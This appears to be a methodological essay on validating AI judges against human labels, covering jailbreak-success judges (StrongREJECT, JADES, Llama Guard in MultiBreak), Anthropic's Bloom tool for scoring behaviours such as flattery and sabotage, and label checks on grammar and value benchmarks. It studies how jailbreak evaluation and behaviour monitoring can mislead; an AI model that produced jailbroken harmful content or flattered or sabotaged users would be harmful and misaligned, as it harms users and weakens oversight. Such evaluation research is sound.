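| StrongREJECT, trained model | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.244 | 0.900 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.196 | 0.846 |

The labels were skewed even with the added model. The rubric judge's MAE was 0.039 on responses that people scored 0 and 0.196 on the others. Its overall MAE was 0.077, which implies that people scored about 24% of the responses above 0. The average human score works out to about 0.19.

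Bias matters here because papers on jailbreaks publish average success rates. Searching for refusal phrases would give an average of about 0.67 instead of 0.19. Souly and colleagues also report the mean absolute error (MAE), because positive and negative errors can cancel out in the bias.

But the MAE is averaged over all responses, and most of them are harmless. A judge that gave every response a 0 would have an MAE of about 0.19, better than at least four of the judges that Souly and colleagues compared with their own. OpenAI's moderation API, a filter that flags harmful content, behaved much like this constant judge. Its overall MAE was slightly lower than that of PAIR, a prompt that asks a model how badly a response violates safety guidelines. On the responses that people scored above 0, its error was more than three times as large as PAIR's.

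The third figure would be just as misleading on its own, because a judge that gave everything a 1 would have an MAE of about 0.2 on those responses, close to the best in the table. Averaging the errors on the two groups with equal weight avoids both problems and gives 0.12 for the rubric judge, 0.21 for PAIR and 0.39 for the moderation API.

The Spearman correlation compares the ranking of the 17 methods by average judge score with their ranking by average human score. Researchers often use a judge to find the most effective attack, but even a judge with small errors could favour certain methods. The search for refusal phrases ranked the methods partly in reverse. Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks that stop a model from refusing also tend to make its answers less useful, so a judge that looks only for refusals overrates those methods.

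This correlation uses only responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo, so differences between models can't inflate it, but it rests on 17 points. The usual approximate interval is 0.73 to 0.96 for the trained version of StrongREJECT and 0.55 to 0.93 for HarmBench, another team's classifier for harmful behaviour. The correlation is therefore good evidence against searching for refusal phrases but weak evidence for choosing between the top three judges. Spearman ranks the trained version first, but MAE ranks the rubric version first.

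### The same judges on two golden sets

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six jailbreak judges on two golden sets, with the same underlying model for all five judges that needed one. JailbreakQR has 400 responses, including refusals, and the reported figures imply that about 53% were at least partly successful jailbreaks. JailMeter-Eva has 330 responses without refusals, 73 (22%) of which were successful jailbreaks.

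JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, came first on both sets, and StrongREJECT's rubric version came second. The last three rows of the following table are reconstructed from Mu's figures.

| | JADES: JailbreakQR | JADES: JailMeter-Eva | StrongREJECT: JailbreakQR | StrongREJECT: JailMeter-Eva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.923 | 0.952 | 0.895 | 0.930 |
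| F1 | 0.925 | 0.893 | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| True-positive rate | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| True-negative rate | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Mu notes that accuracy can overstate a judge's quality on the skewed set, citing JailbreakBench, a judge that makes a single overall decision. JailbreakBench had an accuracy of 85.5% on that set but a precision of only 64.7%. A judge that never flagged anything would have had an accuracy of 77.9%.

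The two best judges did slightly better on each class in JailMeter-Eva, and their F1 fell only because successful jailbreaks were rarer. Mu also takes the lower precision and F1 on JailMeter-Eva as evidence that its responses are harder to classify, but they weren't harder for these two judges. The responses may still be harder for other judges, but a lower F1 isn't enough to show that.

Mu includes the false-positive rate because false alarms inflate an attack's reported success rate. Missed jailbreaks have the opposite effect. JailbreakBench raised 30 false alarms on JailMeter-Eva and missed 18 jailbreaks, so it would give a success rate of 25.8% instead of the true 22.1%.

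JADES made 16 errors on this set and StrongREJECT made 23, a difference of only seven responses. The shared model ran at a setting that makes its answers vary from run to run, so repeated runs would show how stable that lead is. Each golden set also comes from the developers of one of the six judges, and JailbreakQR comes from the developers of JADES. JADES's first place on JailMeter-Eva is therefore more convincing than its result on JailbreakQR.

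### When most responses are harmful

A benchmark of successful attacks has the opposite skew. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 10,389 multi-turn jailbreaks. It checks two judges against human labels on five models' responses, and reports agreement, kappa and the false-positive rate. These figures are consistent with 149 responses per model, with the harmful share ranging from 70% to 94% across models.

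On the responses from a small DeepSeek model, the measures point in different directions:

| | Llama Guard | GPT judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 0.772 | 0.134 |
| Kappa | 0.145 | 0.008 |
| False-positive rate | 0.600 | 0.000 |

The GPT judge has a perfect false-positive rate, but Llama Guard agrees with people far more often, and both have poor kappa scores. People called 134 of the responses harmful and 15 harmless. Llama Guard flagged 109 of the harmful responses and nine of the harmless ones. The GPT judge avoided false positives because it flagged only five responses, all of them harmful.

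Even Llama Guard's agreement is lower than the 0.90 that a judge would get by calling everything harmful. Its false-positive rate is very uncertain, since nine out of 15 is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 80%. Balanced accuracy would have been 0.61 for Llama Guard and 0.52 for the GPT judge, so neither judge was good at telling the two classes apart.

The kappa paradox appears in Song and colleagues' data, although they describe kappa as robust to label imbalance. Llama Guard's kappa was 0.827 on responses from Llama 3.1 and 0.338 on those from GPT-4.1-mini, while its balanced accuracies were much closer, at 0.94 and 0.89. The main difference between the two groups is that about 72% of the first were harmful, compared with 93% of the second.

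The class rates reveal a more serious problem when we compare models:

| Model that wrote the responses | Harmful / harmless | Llama Guard: true-positive rate | GPT judge: true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 134 / 15 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 8B | 140 / 9 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 104 / 45 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 138 / 11 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 108 / 41 | 0.91 | 0.26 |

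The GPT judge flagged 92% of the harmful responses from one model but 4% of those from another. People judged about nine in ten responses from both DeepSeek and GPT-4.1-mini to be harmful, but the judge flagged 3% of DeepSeek's responses and 87% of GPT-4.1-mini's, which would make DeepSeek look far safer. An average over the five models would have hidden these differences.

The benchmark's main results show the same reversal. With one attempt per attack, DeepSeek has the lowest attack success rate of the five models under the GPT judge (27%) but the highest under Llama Guard (83%). In the human check, the GPT judge flagged only 3% of DeepSeek's responses, so the 27% and 3% figures may not be comparable. Different judge models could explain the gap, since Song and colleagues name GPT-4o-mini as the judge in the main experiment and GPT-4.1-mini in the human check.

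### A rank correlation before a cutoff

Bloom is a tool from Anthropic that generates test conversations for a behaviour a researcher wants to study, such as flattery or sabotage. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. To validate the judge, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) scored 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models (12 according to the appendix). Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75.

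With 40 transcripts, the approximate interval for the 0.86 runs from 0.74 to 0.93, which just includes the runner-up's result. The true value is also more likely to be below 0.86 than above it, because the highest of 11 noisy estimates tends to be too high. Gupta and colleagues add that the two Claude models probably benefited from prompts refined on the mistakes those models made during development.

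The transcripts weren't a random sample. Gupta and colleagues chose them from across the range of scores, which prevents most labels from being the same but also makes the correlation higher than it would be on a typical set. If the human scores in ordinary use had half the spread and the judge's errors stayed the same size, a correlation of 0.86 would fall to about 0.64. (This is the formula for Pearson correlation, so it's only a guide.)

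Bloom's headline result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more, but the correlation doesn't show whether the judge's scores reach 7 for the same transcripts as people's scores. A judge that scored everything one point too low, like Judge B in the running example, would have a nearly perfect correlation. But it would give a 6 to every transcript that people scored 7, so none of those transcripts would count toward the headline result.

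Gupta and colleagues recognise this and say they care more about agreement at the extremes than across the whole range. They sorted the scores into low, medium and high groups, with the high group starting at 7, and found that Opus agreed with people most consistently in the low and high groups. Reporting the true-positive and true-negative rates at the cutoff would make that finding precise, although the rates would still be uncertain with only 40 transcripts. If people had scored 13 of the 40 at 7 or more, and the judge had scored 12 of those at 7 or more too, the interval for its true-positive rate would run from 0.67 to 0.99.

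In a separate experiment, Gupta and colleagues tested the whole tool more directly. They instructed models to show ten unusual behaviours and checked whether Bloom reported higher rates for these models than for the same models without the instructions. It did for nine of the ten behaviours. For the tenth, self-promotion, they read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often. This is good evidence that the judge can detect large differences between models, but a cutoff that is one point off could still hide a small difference.

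### High agreement with few errors found

Judges can also check a benchmark's labels. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, studied pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, with one labelled acceptable and the other unacceptable. For each of 348 English pairs, about 20 people had chosen the more natural sentence. In 19 pairs (5.5%), at most half chose the sentence labelled acceptable. Tang and Qu point out that such a pair isn't necessarily wrong, since dialects differ, but these are the pairs validation should find.

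Tang and Qu asked three language models to make the same choice. A model flags a pair if it prefers the sentence labelled unacceptable. To compare the models with people, Tang and Qu repeatedly set aside one, three or five of the human raters, then tested both the models and those raters against the majority judgment of the remaining raters.

| | Agreement with the majority | Share of unsupported pairs found |
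|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.869 | 0.47 |
| Majority of five people | 0.934 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.953 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.940 | 0.20 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.937 | 0.17 |
| Majority of the three models | 0.949 | 0.11 |

Every model has higher agreement than five people, but never flagging a pair would give an agreement of about 0.945, higher than two of the three models. The panel of models flagged 1.7% of the pairs, about six, and people supported the labels of most of those. A single person has the lowest agreement in the table but finds more of the unsupported pairs than any of the models. Balanced accuracy would have made this clear, since it is roughly two thirds for one person and between 0.54 and 0.58 for the models.

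The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 19 unsupported pairs. In a comparison Tang and Qu had planned, the best model-based check had a lower F1 on the unsupported pairs than three people did, but the interval for the difference included zero. Their other main dataset has 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, of which 112 were unsupported. The models found 38–46% of these, much closer to the 50% that one person found.

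When the models rated each sentence separately from 1 to 5, they found more of the unsupported English pairs (38–52%), but at least four in five of their flags were wrong. Tang and Qu then used Gemini's ratings to filter both datasets and tested ten other language models on what remained. Among pairs whose labels people supported, these models' accuracy was 18.9 percentage points lower on the flagged pairs than on the rest. Deleting all flagged pairs raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number at random.

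A team that deleted the pairs the judge flagged would overestimate how well models know grammar, even though the ranking of the ten models hardly changed. Tang and Qu therefore recommend having people review these pairs instead. That would catch the judge's false alarms, but the unsupported pairs it missed would stay in the benchmark.

### Perfect agreement that drops out

In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) asked 1,079 people which of 19 human values, such as equality or tradition, they saw in social media posts. The 5,211 posts received 32,370 annotations, each with a score from 0 to 6 for every value. Most posts express few values, so many of the scores are 0.

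To compare two annotations of a post, Epstein and colleagues computed the Spearman correlation between the two lists of 19 scores, then averaged the correlations over posts. If two people give a post all zeros, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined and the pair is excluded from the average. If each person instead gives one value a 1 and the other 18 a 0, but they choose different values, their correlation is −1/18, or about −0.06. This suggests no agreement, although the mean absolute difference between their scores is only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 6.

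Epstein and colleagues therefore call the correlation an extremely conservative measure and use it only for comparisons. People's average correlation was 0.201 with each other, 0.165 with GPT-4o, 0.294 with a version of GPT-4o trained on average human scores, and 0.334 with a model that also adapted to the individual.

Dropping pairs can also make agreement look better than it was. If a person gives a post all zeros and the judge finds six values in it, they clearly disagree, but the pair is dropped because the person's list is constant, so the disagreement doesn't lower the judge's score. Readers would need to know how many pairs were dropped from each comparison, and in how many of those only one list was constant.

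Epstein and colleagues also report absolute errors, which include the all-zero cases. On 1,496 posts held back from training, the trained GPT-4o's ratings differed by an average of 0.763 points from the average human score, rounded to a whole number. An individual's ratings differed by 1.113 points from the average of the other people. This supports the finding that the model predicts the typical rating better than one person does, but part of its lead is expected because training on averages removes much of the noise in a single person's rating.

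These figures would be easier to interpret alongside the error of a judge that always answered 0, especially for rarely expressed values. For personal security, the model's error was 0.395 and an individual's was 0.414, compared with 0.971 and 1.620 for humility. If almost nobody saw personal security in the posts, a judge that never found it would also have a small error.
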